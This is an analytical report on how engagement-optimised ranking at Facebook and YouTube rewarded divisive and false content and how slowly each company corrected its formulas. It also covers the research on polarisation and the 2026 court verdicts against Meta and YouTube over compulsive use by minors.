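Facebook also ranked a post higher if its software predicted that other people would comment on it or share it as it passed from one resharer to the next, a factor the company called "downstream MSI". Facebook never published the formula, but a simplified version shows how much this extra term can matter. Suppose the software is choosing what to show a user called Ana. It predicts a 40% chance that she will like the photograph, a 5% chance that she will leave a significant comment and a 0.1% chance that she will reshare it, which would add 20 points from her friends. For the argument, the chances are 10%, 3% and 2%, and a reshare would set off a quarrel worth 200 points.

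| | From Ana herself | Downstream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.40 × 1 + 0.05 × 30 = 1.90 | 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 | 1.92 |
| Argument | 0.10 × 1 + 0.03 × 30 = 1.00 | 0.02 × 200 = 4.00 | 5.00 |

The photograph would rank first if only Ana's own likely reactions counted. The downstream term moves the argument above it, even though she is unlikely to interact with the argument. This matters because Facebook's researchers found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

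### From a hunch to a finding

The earliest warning came before launch, when an employee asked, as devil's advocate, whether counting each reaction as five likes would put more controversial than agreeable content in the feed (Nieman Lab, 2021, summarising the Washington Post's reporting). The employee contrasted a dull post about buying a coffee with an invented headline about one political figure punching another. Colleagues replied that this was possible and that they were working to avoid promoting bait. The prediction was good, but the correction delay can't be counted from this warning because nobody had yet measured any harm.

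Most likely, reactions had a small advantage over likes from early 2017, and Facebook settled on a weight of five while building MSI. Search Engine Journal's *Facebook Reactions Now More Important Than Likes* relayed a public statement that reactions would count slightly more than likes, with all five reactions weighted equally. Digital Trends placed that statement just after the feature's first anniversary, in February 2017. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* dates the fivefold weight to 2017, but the internal note that Metz describes lists five points as the final weight for early 2018.

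In the summer of 2018, less than a year after the launch, Facebook's own surveys found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain. A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care struggled. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Peretti also had a commercial reason to complain, because BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year.

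Facebook's researchers checked the claim against their own data. An internal memo from November 2018 reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative, and that the pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and domains. Its author warned that some publishers would try to provoke negative comments to get more clicks. The memo is the best choice for the first documented evidence of harm because it was based on measurements and connected them to the ranking's incentives.

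Political parties also responded to the new ranking. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported on conversations with European parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change, and Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and they might prefer to blame an algorithm. In Spain, the security firm Constella Intelligence measured a 43% rise in insults and threats on public political pages. But the 15 months it studied began with the clashes over Catalan independence in the autumn of 2017, which would have made people angrier under any ranking formula.

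NewsWhip, an outside tracking company, could count reactions to posts but did not know how many points each one earned. In early 2019 it found that divisive subjects such as abortion and guns had risen in the feed and that "angry" dominated many pages, as reported in Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change has spurred an angry*. That April, Facebook employees began collecting evidence of how political figures exploited the "angry" button. By November a study had found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" were more common on civic misinformation, civic toxicity and anti-vaccine posts than on other civic and health posts. In December a researcher pointed out that Zuckerberg had once told a user who wanted a "dislike" button to use the angry face, which at the time made the feed show that user more of the same.

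### The order in which the weights moved

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Reactions fall from 5 points to 4 |
| Early 2020 | Reactions fall again, with "angry" at 1.5 |
| Spring 2020 | Facebook removes downstream scoring from civic and health posts |
| Around 1 October 2020 | "Angry" falls to 0, "haha", "wow" and "sad" to 1, and "love" and "care" to 2 |
| August 2021 | Facebook expands tests that give less weight to likely comments and shares on political posts |

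Every change in the table came before the September 2021 leak. The first two gave every emoji the same weight. When a researcher asked in January 2020 why "angry" would keep the same weight as "love", a colleague answered that "the voice of caution won out", because different weights would mean passing judgement on people's emotions. That worry was reasonable, since an angry reaction to a report of police brutality doesn't mean the report is bad. But equal weights were also a judgement, because they treated anger and affection as equally good reasons to spread a post.

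After Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, according to company data scientists cited by Nieman Lab. Users were as active as before. Measured harm therefore fell, at least in what people saw, with no apparent loss to the company.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a point in Facebook's defence that helps explain why. People used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so at equal weights "angry" supplied only 3 or 4% of the two emojis' combined points. Cato concluded that "love" had far more influence on the feed. That is true in total, but the totals don't show how "angry" affected the posts that worried the data scientists, because angry reactions were concentrated on the worst of them. Removing a small, concentrated source of points can lower those posts in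 the feed and leave the rest almost unchanged.

The correction was still partial. Under the October 2020 reaction weights, with everything else unchanged, the invented argument drops from 426 points to 386 and the wedding photograph from 110 to 98. The argument keeps its lead because most of its points come from comments. Facebook also planned to filter out some comments, including single-character and deleted ones, but an ordinary angry paragraph would still count.

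Changing weights also limited how far the formula could inflate a post's score, which the company's usual remedy could not do. When the software classified a post as harmful, it could "demote" the post by cutting its score in half. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and it takes 20 halvings to bring a billion below a thousand. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working".

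The company considered how these changes would look in public, although no exposé of the weights had forced it to make them. In May 2020, the press reported on a 2018 internal presentation warning that Facebook's algorithms exploited the brain's attraction to divisiveness. Two months later, the team setting the new weights asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 for "angry" would be more "externally defendable". Internal data seems to have prompted the cut, but the prospect of having to explain the number in public may have determined its size.

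### A fix that had to pass the test of the metric it would change

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", meaning posts that reach someone who neither knows nor follows the original author. Facebook later tested reducing downstream scoring for civic and health posts. The reduction cut the spread of false content in early tests, and the company made the change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other topics. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that he was open to testing, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

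That condition was very hard to meet. MSI counted comments and reshares, and the proposal was meant to stop the feed from seeking out posts that provoked them, so it would probably lower MSI if it worked. Any fix was therefore judged by the same metric that was suspect. Dropping "angry" reactions met the condition because they were rare enough to remove without lowering MSI.

Facebook responded faster when MSI hurt usage. In April 2018, three months after the launch, it found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries for a "more balanced strategy" with more video. That took about five months, compared with roughly a year and a half from the memo on outrage to the first limit on downstream scoring. By early 2019 the ranking team had also concluded that MSI no longer helped increase visits.

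How much the company stood to lose is less clear. Both main accounts indicate that MSI was good for business, but they disagree about its effect on the time people spent on the platform. Hagey and Horwitz, drawing on tests from August 2018, report that time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and daily use mostly improved. Metz describes a research note from November 2019, according to which MSI had raised daily use, revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds. The note covers all of 2018, so the tests may have caught an early dip in time spent.

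Politics was another obstacle. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) reported on internal documents that attribute some abandoned fixes to that fear. Facebook denied withholding any change because of its likely effect on one party. Republican leaders had complained, and they met Facebook executives in June 2018. Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign, saw the talk of a "healthy" feed as cover for reducing conservative videos. This is all consistent with Stepanov's memo, which is stronger evidence because it records the reason the chief executive gave at the time.

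Facebook treated the same repair as an emergency measure in some countries. An internal note, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a month-long test in most of the countries the company considered at highest risk, excluding the United States. The test covered 4% of users, and three-quarters of them received one of three changes: a limit on the speed of reshares, a limit on their depth, or the removal of downstream scoring for shares. Facebook wanted to learn which worked best against inflammatory content in a crisis. It was already changing downstream scoring in Ethiopia and Myanmar when Stepanov made her request.

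The correction delay for the "angry" weight was 23 months from the November 2018 memo, or 11 months from the study that tied angry reactions to misinformation. The delay for downstream scoring outside civic and health posts has no end date. The August 2021 tests moved toward a correction, but only for political content, and Hagey and Horwitz trace them to user surveys and to criticism of Facebook's role before the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The public learned of the memos 34 months after the first was written, and no dated change to the weights can be traced to that exposure.

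### Whether the feed makes people more divided

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, argued that people will exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to find and limit such abuse. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI had not been a "sea change", since the feed already counted likes, comments and shares, and that the company had run three tests before launch. Stone's point is sound, but the employees had made a weaker claim in their memos, which were about what the feed rewarded.

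The best evidence on that narrower question comes from Twitter. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement ranking showed people in early 2023 with those they would have seen in a chronological feed. Among political posts, 62% of those in the engagement-ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the political posts selected by the algorithm. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but it also tended to show them fewer posts from the other side.

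It is harder to establish whether such posts change people. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company, to give randomly chosen US users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). They spent much less time on Facebook and saw less uncivil content, but more content from untrustworthy sources. The users' political attitudes did not measurably change. A companion experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (2023), removed all reshared posts, a far more drastic change than ending downstream scoring. Participants saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but were no less polarised.

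Meta could fairly cite these results, and they make it hard to argue that the feed was a main cause of American polarisation. But they are a poor test of the 2018 weights, because the experiments ran from late September to late December 2020. For nearly all of that period, the ordinary feed used for comparison already gave "angry" no points, and Facebook had removed downstream scoring for civic posts months earlier. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Facebook also switched on emergency ranking measures around the election, which reduced untrustworthy news in the comparison feed. Different dates would not have fixed the design's other limit, which is that moving a few thousand users to a different feed gives a party no reason to become more polite when, like the Polish party, it writes its posts for everybody.

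Later experiments on X did find effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) used a browser extension and a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes and move them up or down in people's feeds for ten days during the 2024 US campaign. People who saw less of this content felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The effect was small, but so was the change to their feeds. Because the extension moved only the hostile posts, the experiment gives more direct evidence about the choice of ranking weights than a switch to chronological order does.

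*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues, tracked users for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several issues, though no more hostile to the other party. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. If that holds for other feeds, correcting a ranking formula stops it from causing further changes in users but doesn't reverse the earlier ones.

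### Facebook's feed today

Facebook has since moved away from the purpose it announced in 2018. *Facebook just updated its feed* (Seipel, 2024) described an update that gave users more recommended content from strangers. In November 2025, a US judge in an antitrust case against Meta found that people spent only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at friends' content. A formula that discounted interactions between strangers by 70% would make little sense for such a feed.

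Meta also reversed part of the August 2021 change. In January 2025 it announced that it would treat civic posts from accounts a person follows more like any other content, and rank them on signals such as likes and views. Meta presented this as a matter of free expression and of giving people the political content they wanted. Nothing in the public record suggests that new evidence about harm prompted the reversal.

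According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, several machine-learning models together rank posts from the friends, Pages and groups a user has chosen, and the models and their inputs change frequently. A second system, described in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, picks suggestions from elsewhere. Bell (2026) reported in *Don't like your Facebook feed?* that Meta began asking people in October 2026 what they would rather see in their feed. The effect of their answers depends on how many points those answers earn relative to everything else the models predict. Meta doesn't publish these values, so nobody outside the company can check whether an "angry" reaction is still worth zero points.

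## Replacing a metric or adding exceptions at YouTube

YouTube has repaired its recommendations in two ways, whereas Facebook repaired its feed mostly by changing how many points each reaction earned. In 2012 YouTube replaced its metric and began ranking videos mainly by watch time instead of clicks. In January 2019 it kept its metrics but added an exception for "borderline" videos, such as conspiracy theories and fake cures, which it now recommends less often. This came about 26 months after a former YouTube engineer gathered the first public evidence of a problem. An outside study found that the exception nearly eliminated some falsehoods from recommendations while others kept spreading.

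### What each repair does to a ranking

Suppose a viewer has just finished a video about back pain, and the software is choosing the next one from four candidates. The numbers in this example are invented, and the scoring is much simpler than YouTube's. The watch-time score is the chance of a click multiplied by the minutes a person watches after clicking. The satisfaction score multiplies the watch-time score by the share of viewers who rate the video highly.

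| Candidate | Chance of a click | Minutes watched | Viewers who rate it highly | Watch-time score | Satisfaction score | Watch-time score with an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait: "One trick ends back pain" | 30% | 1 | 10% | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| A physiotherapist's lesson | 10% | 6 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| "The cure doctors are hiding" | 12% | 15 | 70% | 1.80 | 1.26 | 0.18 |
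| A talk show whose guest hints at the same cure | 8% | 10 | 70% | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

Ranking by clicks puts clickbait at the top. Ranking by watch time sends clickbait to the bottom, but it puts a video about a hidden cure at the top because people who believe it watch for 15 minutes. The satisfaction score doesn't help much, since believers also enjoy the video.

In the last column, the system keeps watch time as its metric and adds an exception. A classifier (software that sorts videos into categories) labels the hidden cure as false, and the system cuts its score by 90%. The talk show then comes first because the classifier misses it. Replacing the metric can reorder every video, whereas an exception lowers only the videos the classifier catches and still rewards similar ones that it misses. The company also gives up less with an exception because it keeps the metric its business relies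 on.

### From clicks to hours

Cristos Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, when the team prioritised views. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* recounts that engineers had set a learning algorithm to maximise clicks, and views surged. Then the team noticed that people were hopping from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones. Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights might click a promising thumbnail and find a person in a bedroom talking about the match.

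In March 2012, YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* announced that "time watched" would become the leading signal for recommendations. YouTube extended the change to search in October and reported "less clicking, more watching" in its experiments. Goodrow wrote in a 2021 account for YouTube that views fell by 20% as soon as recommendations began using watch time.

This change did correct the clickbait problem, little more than a year after Goodrow started the job. YouTube accepted a large drop in its old metric, while Facebook's managers later refused to accept one in theirs. But clickbait was also bad for YouTube. Daily Herald's *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a syndicated Bloomberg investigation, reports that the company concluded in 2012 that more viewing meant more room for ads. YouTube set a goal of one billion hours of viewing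 a day and reached it in October 2016.

### The case against watch time

The new metric rewarded any video that held people's attention, including false ones. The engineering team increased the metric it was given. Paul Covington, an engineer on the team who co-wrote a 2016 paper on the recommendation software, explained at a conference: "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric".

Before leaving in 2016, Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google, suggested that YouTube stop recommending videos that came close to breaking its rules. The head of YouTube policy received the proposal, and the company turned it down. By its own account, YouTube had already been keeping racy and violent videos out of recommendations since 2011 and had begun demoting sensational tabloid videos in 2015. Demoting salacious or tabloid material raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months.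 If that result dates from 2015, YouTube had reason to think in 2016 that it could add an exception without reducing watch time.

Guillaume Chaslot, who had worked on the recommendations and left Google in 2013, gave the first warnings from outside the company. On the eve of the 2016 US election, he collected the videos YouTube recommended after searches for the two main candidates. The Markup recounts that more than 80% favoured Donald Trump, whichever candidate he had searched for, and that Chaslot described many as divisive and fake news. The following April, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Youtube recommends alternative facts* (2017) relayed the further finding that 70% of the recommendations after a video on climate change called it a hoax, compared with 25% of the first twenty Google results for a question about global warming.

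In March 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism* (Morris, 2018) reported that when people searched for political topics, YouTube's software nudged them towards more extreme videos on both the left and the right.

YouTube replied that borderline videos are no more engaging on average than other videos, and that flat-earth videos get far fewer views each than videos saying the earth is round. That may well be true, but recommendation software picks individual videos for individual viewers, so a category can do badly overall and still supply the video that keeps a particular person watching. In early 2018 an employee grouped "alt-right" videos into an imaginary category and found that its engagement was comparable to that of music,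 sports and gaming. A person familiar with the executive team told Bloomberg that the executives did not recall seeing the experiment.

### Asking viewers whether they were satisfied

YouTube had meanwhile begun to change the metric again. In January 2017 it added a measure of satisfaction based on a survey of nearly 10% of users, according to Arab News. One version asked people to rate a video they had recently watched on a five-step scale from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". Most people never answer such surveys, so YouTube trained a model on the replies it received to predict how everyone else would answer. It later described the result as "valued watchtime", which counts only the time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars out of five.

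Satisfaction is a better proxy for value than viewing time alone, because it gives less weight to time viewers feel they wasted, but it does not measure whether a video is true. In 2017 Goodrow said he would love the surveys to push down videos denying the moon landing, but conceded that "people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things". Arab News reported that maximising viewing time was still YouTube's chief goal that year.

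A YouTube spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the company had added a measure of social responsibility to its algorithm in late 2016, with inputs that included shares, likes and dislikes. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, objected that fans of extremist channels like what they watch. The five latest videos from Red Ice TV, which critics accused of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes.

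*YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) described two newer internal metrics. One counted all the time people spent on the site, including time reading and writing comments, so if anything it strengthened the old objective. The other, "quality watch time", was supposed to identify videos that did more than keep people on their phones, but in April 2019 the company was still deciding how to calculate it. YouTube would not say whether it had abandoned ordinary watch time.

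### The exception of January 2019

On 24 January 2019, BuzzFeed News published 147 tests in which reporters searched YouTube for a news topic and then repeatedly clicked the top recommendation, playing 2,221 videos in total. In ten steps, one path went from a BBC clip of a speech by the politician Nancy Pelosi to videos about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal. Other paths ended in videos of magic tricks or professional poker. The reporters called the algorithm an "engagement monster" but found little overt ideological bias.

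The next day YouTube announced that it would recommend less borderline content. Kelleher (2019), in *Up Next*, thought the announcement was a response to the article. The article may well have determined the date, but YouTube is unlikely to have developed the policy overnight, because it required trained evaluators and software. The most plausible trigger is accumulated public and political pressure. The press had been writing about conspiracy videos for two years, and members of Congress had questioned Google's chief executive about them the month before.

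YouTube said in its announcement that the change would affect less than 1% of the content on the site and would begin with a very small set of videos in the United States. Borderline videos would stay online and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

To find these videos, YouTube relies on outside evaluators, who judge whether a video is inaccurate, deceptive or intolerant, and whether it could cause harm. A video can receive up to nine opinions, and doctors help judge medical claims. YouTube then uses the consensus to train models that predict how evaluators would judge videos they haven't seen. According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, these models review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. The system demotes videos they classify as borderline.

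A spokesperson told Gizmodo, "We don't determine what is borderline under our policies", and pointed to the evaluators. But the evaluators apply more than 160 pages of guidelines that Google wrote, and YouTube decides how far to demote a video.

### A fall of 70% and a fall of 40%

In June 2019 the company reported that US views of such videos from recommendations had dropped by over 50% (YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019)). By December it had made more than 30 changes and reported that US watch time for them from recommendations of channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to had fallen by an average of 70%. According to a footnote, this compares the 28 days to 14 October 2019 with the start of the effort in January.

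The figure is probably accurate for what it covers, but it leaves out subscribers, other countries and the months after October. YouTube didn't give the hours of viewing behind the percentage, only that borderline videos made up a fraction of 1% of US viewing. It also didn't explain how it counted those videos. If it used the same classifier that it uses to demote them, the count would also leave out any the classifier missed.

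Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos*, checked the claim from outside YouTube. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and collected the first 20 recommendations, for a total of over eight million. Their classifier used each video's text and comments to estimate how likely it was to promote a conspiracy theory. In a test on 340 videos, it flagged 86% of the conspiratorial ones, and 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial. To allow for false alarms, the researchers counted a video with a 75% likelihood as three-quarters of a conspiracy video.

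The share of conspiratorial recommendations peaked at almost 10% around the end of 2018, just before YouTube's announcement, and fell briefly to 3% in early June 2019. YouTube's baseline was therefore close to a peak, and some of the decline might have happened anyway. With more weight given to recommendations beside popular videos, the share rebounded after May, and by the end of the study it was only 40% lower than at the announcement.

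One percentage measures watch time and the other measures the share of recommendations, so they don't contradict each other. The study's more revealing result is that conspiratorial recommendations shifted to different channels. Ten channels that had supplied over 20% of them before April 2019 fell to less than 0.5%, while five others, including Fox News and Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. Most of the rising channels mixed ordinary videos with conspiratorial ones, much like the invented talk show.

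The results also varied by topic. The study found few recommendations for the three examples YouTube had named (flat-earth claims, miracle cures and falsehoods about 9/11), but claims that aliens built the pyramids continued to do well. Hany Farid, one of the researchers, concluded that YouTube could suppress what it chose to: "They use the word 'can't' when they mean 'won't.'"

YouTube spokesman Farshad Shadloo objected that the researchers had collected recommendations without logging in, which isn't how most people use the site, and that their list of channels was subjective. Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who reviewed the work for a New York Times article carried by NZ Herald, thought the method was valid for tracking the rate over time but agreed that it couldn't show the effect on users because it missed personalised recommendations.

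### Whether recommendations radicalised viewers

Early audits supported part of Tufekci's warning. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019) simulated walks through YouTube's recommendations and found that they could lead from two milder political communities to alt-right channels. The simulations didn't measure how often people followed those paths, but later work looked at what real people did.

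*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022) tracked people using YouTube in 2020 and found that viewers of extremist channels mostly sought them out. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026), which reviews this research, says such viewing is concentrated among people who already have high gender or racial resentment. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) cites a study of 915 users in which 9.2% had watched an extreme channel, but under 1% of the recommendations people followed led to one.

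*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) tested cause more directly. Some bots copied the viewing histories of real users, while others started the same way and then followed only the recommendations. On average, following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing, and the difference was largest for heavy partisans. Earlier bot studies had found that blindly following recommendations leads to ideologically biased videos. Both findings can be true, because recommendations can be biased and still be less partisan than what a committed partisan would choose.

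These results are strong evidence against the idea that YouTube's software was turning large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremists by 2020. They are weaker evidence about 2016 or 2018, because the 2020 data come from after YouTube added the exception. They also leave open how much harm misinformation did, since a false cure can hurt a patient without changing anyone's politics. A seven-minute video titled "Every cancer can be cured in weeks" had over 7 million views by April 2019. If subscriptions are a main route to extreme videos, the January 2019 change did little about that route, because it still allowed recommendations of borderline videos to subscribers.

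### The delay, and what YouTube maximises now

The 2019 change added an exception rather than replacing the metric, so it was only a partial correction. It came 26 months after Chaslot's election data and at least two years after YouTube received Zunger's similar proposal. It did not reach every market where YouTube operates until March 2021, 52 months after the election data. YouTube's stated target is to keep views of borderline videos, when recommended from channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to, below 0.5%. If that means 0.5% of all viewing, and the share of hours is similar, the target would allow about 5 million hours of such viewing in every billion hours watched.

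The metric has changed too, though more gradually. In early 2026, a YouTube help page listed two goals for the algorithm: to help viewers find videos they want to watch, and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". In 2025, according to Search Engine Journal, a YouTube representative named Beaupré described surveys as a supplement to clicks and watch time. YouTube's *Recommendations*, a public description from 2026, adds the channel's reputation and quality.

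Goodrow defended this account under oath in February 2026, in a trial over compulsive use that ended in a verdict against YouTube. "YouTube is not designed to maximise time," he testified, while the plaintiff's lawyer showed him company documents that treated engagement as a priority (The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026)). Watch time is clearly no longer the whole objective, but YouTube hasn't published how much it still counts. Optimising for satisfaction wouldn't make the exception unnecessary either, because, as Goodrow wrote in 2021, someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming the earth is flat, and YouTube still doesn't want to recommend it.

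## Court verdicts over compulsive use of Instagram and YouTube

The trial at which Goodrow defended YouTube ended on 25 March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury held YouTube and Meta liable for harm to a young woman who had used YouTube and Instagram compulsively since childhood. The jury awarded her $6 million. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for misleading the public about risks to children. Neither verdict changed how the feeds work. In August, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to change some features but not its ranking formula, and Meta agreed with 47 states to limit teenagers to two hours a day. The European Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to recommend videos, which would change the system's objective, but the Commission's findings are still preliminary.

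### Suing over the product instead of the posts

Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects online companies from liability for what their users post. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) explains that for decades the law made cases over social media harms hard to bring to trial. The Los Angeles lawyers therefore sued over features the companies had built themselves, such as endless feeds, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. Although a girl who sees a harmful diet video on Instagram can't sue Meta for hosting it, she can argue that the feed had no stopping point and that notifications kept drawing her back, whatever the videos were about.

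Other courts had already accepted similar arguments. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites a 2021 federal appeals ruling on a Snapchat speed filter and a 2025 Nevada ruling on TikTok's allegedly addictive features. Ranking is a harder case, because the company designs the formula but other people write the posts it ranks. In 2024 a federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own "expressive activity", so Section 230 did not protect them. That reasoning may hurt plaintiffs later, because the US Constitution protects expression.

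New Mexico relied on two other kinds of law. A jury first decided whether Meta had broken the state's consumer protection act by misrepresenting its platforms. A judge alone then decided whether the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares. The nuisance claim is more useful for correcting an objective, because a judge can order a defendant to stop a nuisance as well as pay for it.

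### What Meta knew about teenagers

Witnesses in New Mexico described an internal report showing that Meta knew as early as 2018 that autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications were "addictive-like". In June 2019 the company tested which accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children to abuse them, and found that 26% belonged to teenagers. A presentation from May 2020 drew on nearly 80 internal studies and described teenagers as "very vulnerable" because the part of the brain responsible for judgement is still developing. It also contained a chain of arrows from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent.

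The Wall Street Journal published internal research on Instagram and teenagers in September 2021. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, a group of state attorneys general then investigated, and 29 states sued Meta in federal court in 2023. New Mexico filed its own suit on 5 December that year.

The Journal's reports do not seem to have changed the objective. In August 2022 Meta estimated that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it at hours when most people sleep. According to a presentation from June 2023, 21 months after the reports, teen ranking was still "especially driven by engagement terms".

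The Los Angeles jury saw documents about recruiting and keeping children. One read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. Michigan Public reports that when Zuckerberg was asked about such documents, he suggested to the jury that nobody would stay on an app they weren't enjoying. His argument treats continued use as proof of value, which the plaintiff disputed.

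Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who had reviewed the outside study of YouTube, testified in New Mexico that developers choose the goals of a recommendation algorithm. He said Meta could give more weight to safety and well-being, ask users more often what they value, and measure results over longer periods. He had found that very short experiments were common at Meta. A test lasting a few weeks can easily detect a rise in use, but not a sleep problem that takes a year to develop.

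### What the juries decided

The plaintiff in Los Angeles, identified as K.G.M. or Kaley, was 20 at the time of the verdict. She started on YouTube at 6 and on Instagram at 9 or 11, depending on the report. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours. They found that both companies knew their platforms' design or operation was dangerous, or likely to be dangerous, to minors and failed to warn adequately.

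The jurors also found malice, oppression or fraud, and so added $3 million in punitive damages to the $3 million in compensation. They held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. Only nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

Kaley had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, so the jury did not find that social media alone caused her depression and anxiety. The judge told jurors to ignore the content she had watched. The jury also could not decide how the feeds should work. The case was a test for about 2,000 similar suits, so it affects the companies mainly as an indication of how those suits may go.

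In New Mexico, the jury counted 75,000 violations and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each. Its instructions were to count people under 18 who used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. Meta could therefore avoid similar violations by publishing clearer warnings, without changing how it ranks content.

Both companies are appealing the Los Angeles verdict. In early June, the trial judge refused to overturn it or grant a new trial, and Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports. YouTube had also appealed by 15 July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

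### How strong the evidence of harm is

Meta responded to the Los Angeles verdict by saying that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". During the trial, it had pointed to abuse recorded in the plaintiff's medical files and to therapists who had not named social media as the cause. YouTube said that it was a streaming platform, not a social network, and that she had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its endlessly scrolling feed of short videos.

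The New Mexico judge heard population data instead. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, used a 2023 survey of students to estimate that 26% of young people with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. Estimates of this kind usually rest on a formula like the following, where *p* is the share of teenagers exposed and *r* is how many times as likely they are to have the symptoms:

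share caused = p(r − 1) / (1 + p(r − 1))

High school students in New Mexico who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less, so *r* is 1.36. If half of all students used it that often, the share would be 0.18/1.18, or about 15%. But depressed teenagers may use social media more, which could explain some of the gap. If it explains half, *r* falls to 1.18 and the share to about 8%. Ward adjusted for other factors recorded in the survey and also reviewed stronger studies, but data from a single year can't easily show whether the depression or the heavy use came first.

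Jean Twenge, another of the state's experts, testified that most studies following teenagers over time point to social media as a cause of depression, and that people who cut back on it in experiments became less lonely and depressed. Meta's experts replied that the research does not definitively establish cause. The judge found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together. Outside the courtroom, the evidence described in Scientific American (2026) is mixed. Some research finds an effect roughly like that of gambling, but moderate users report higher well-being than people who don't use social media.

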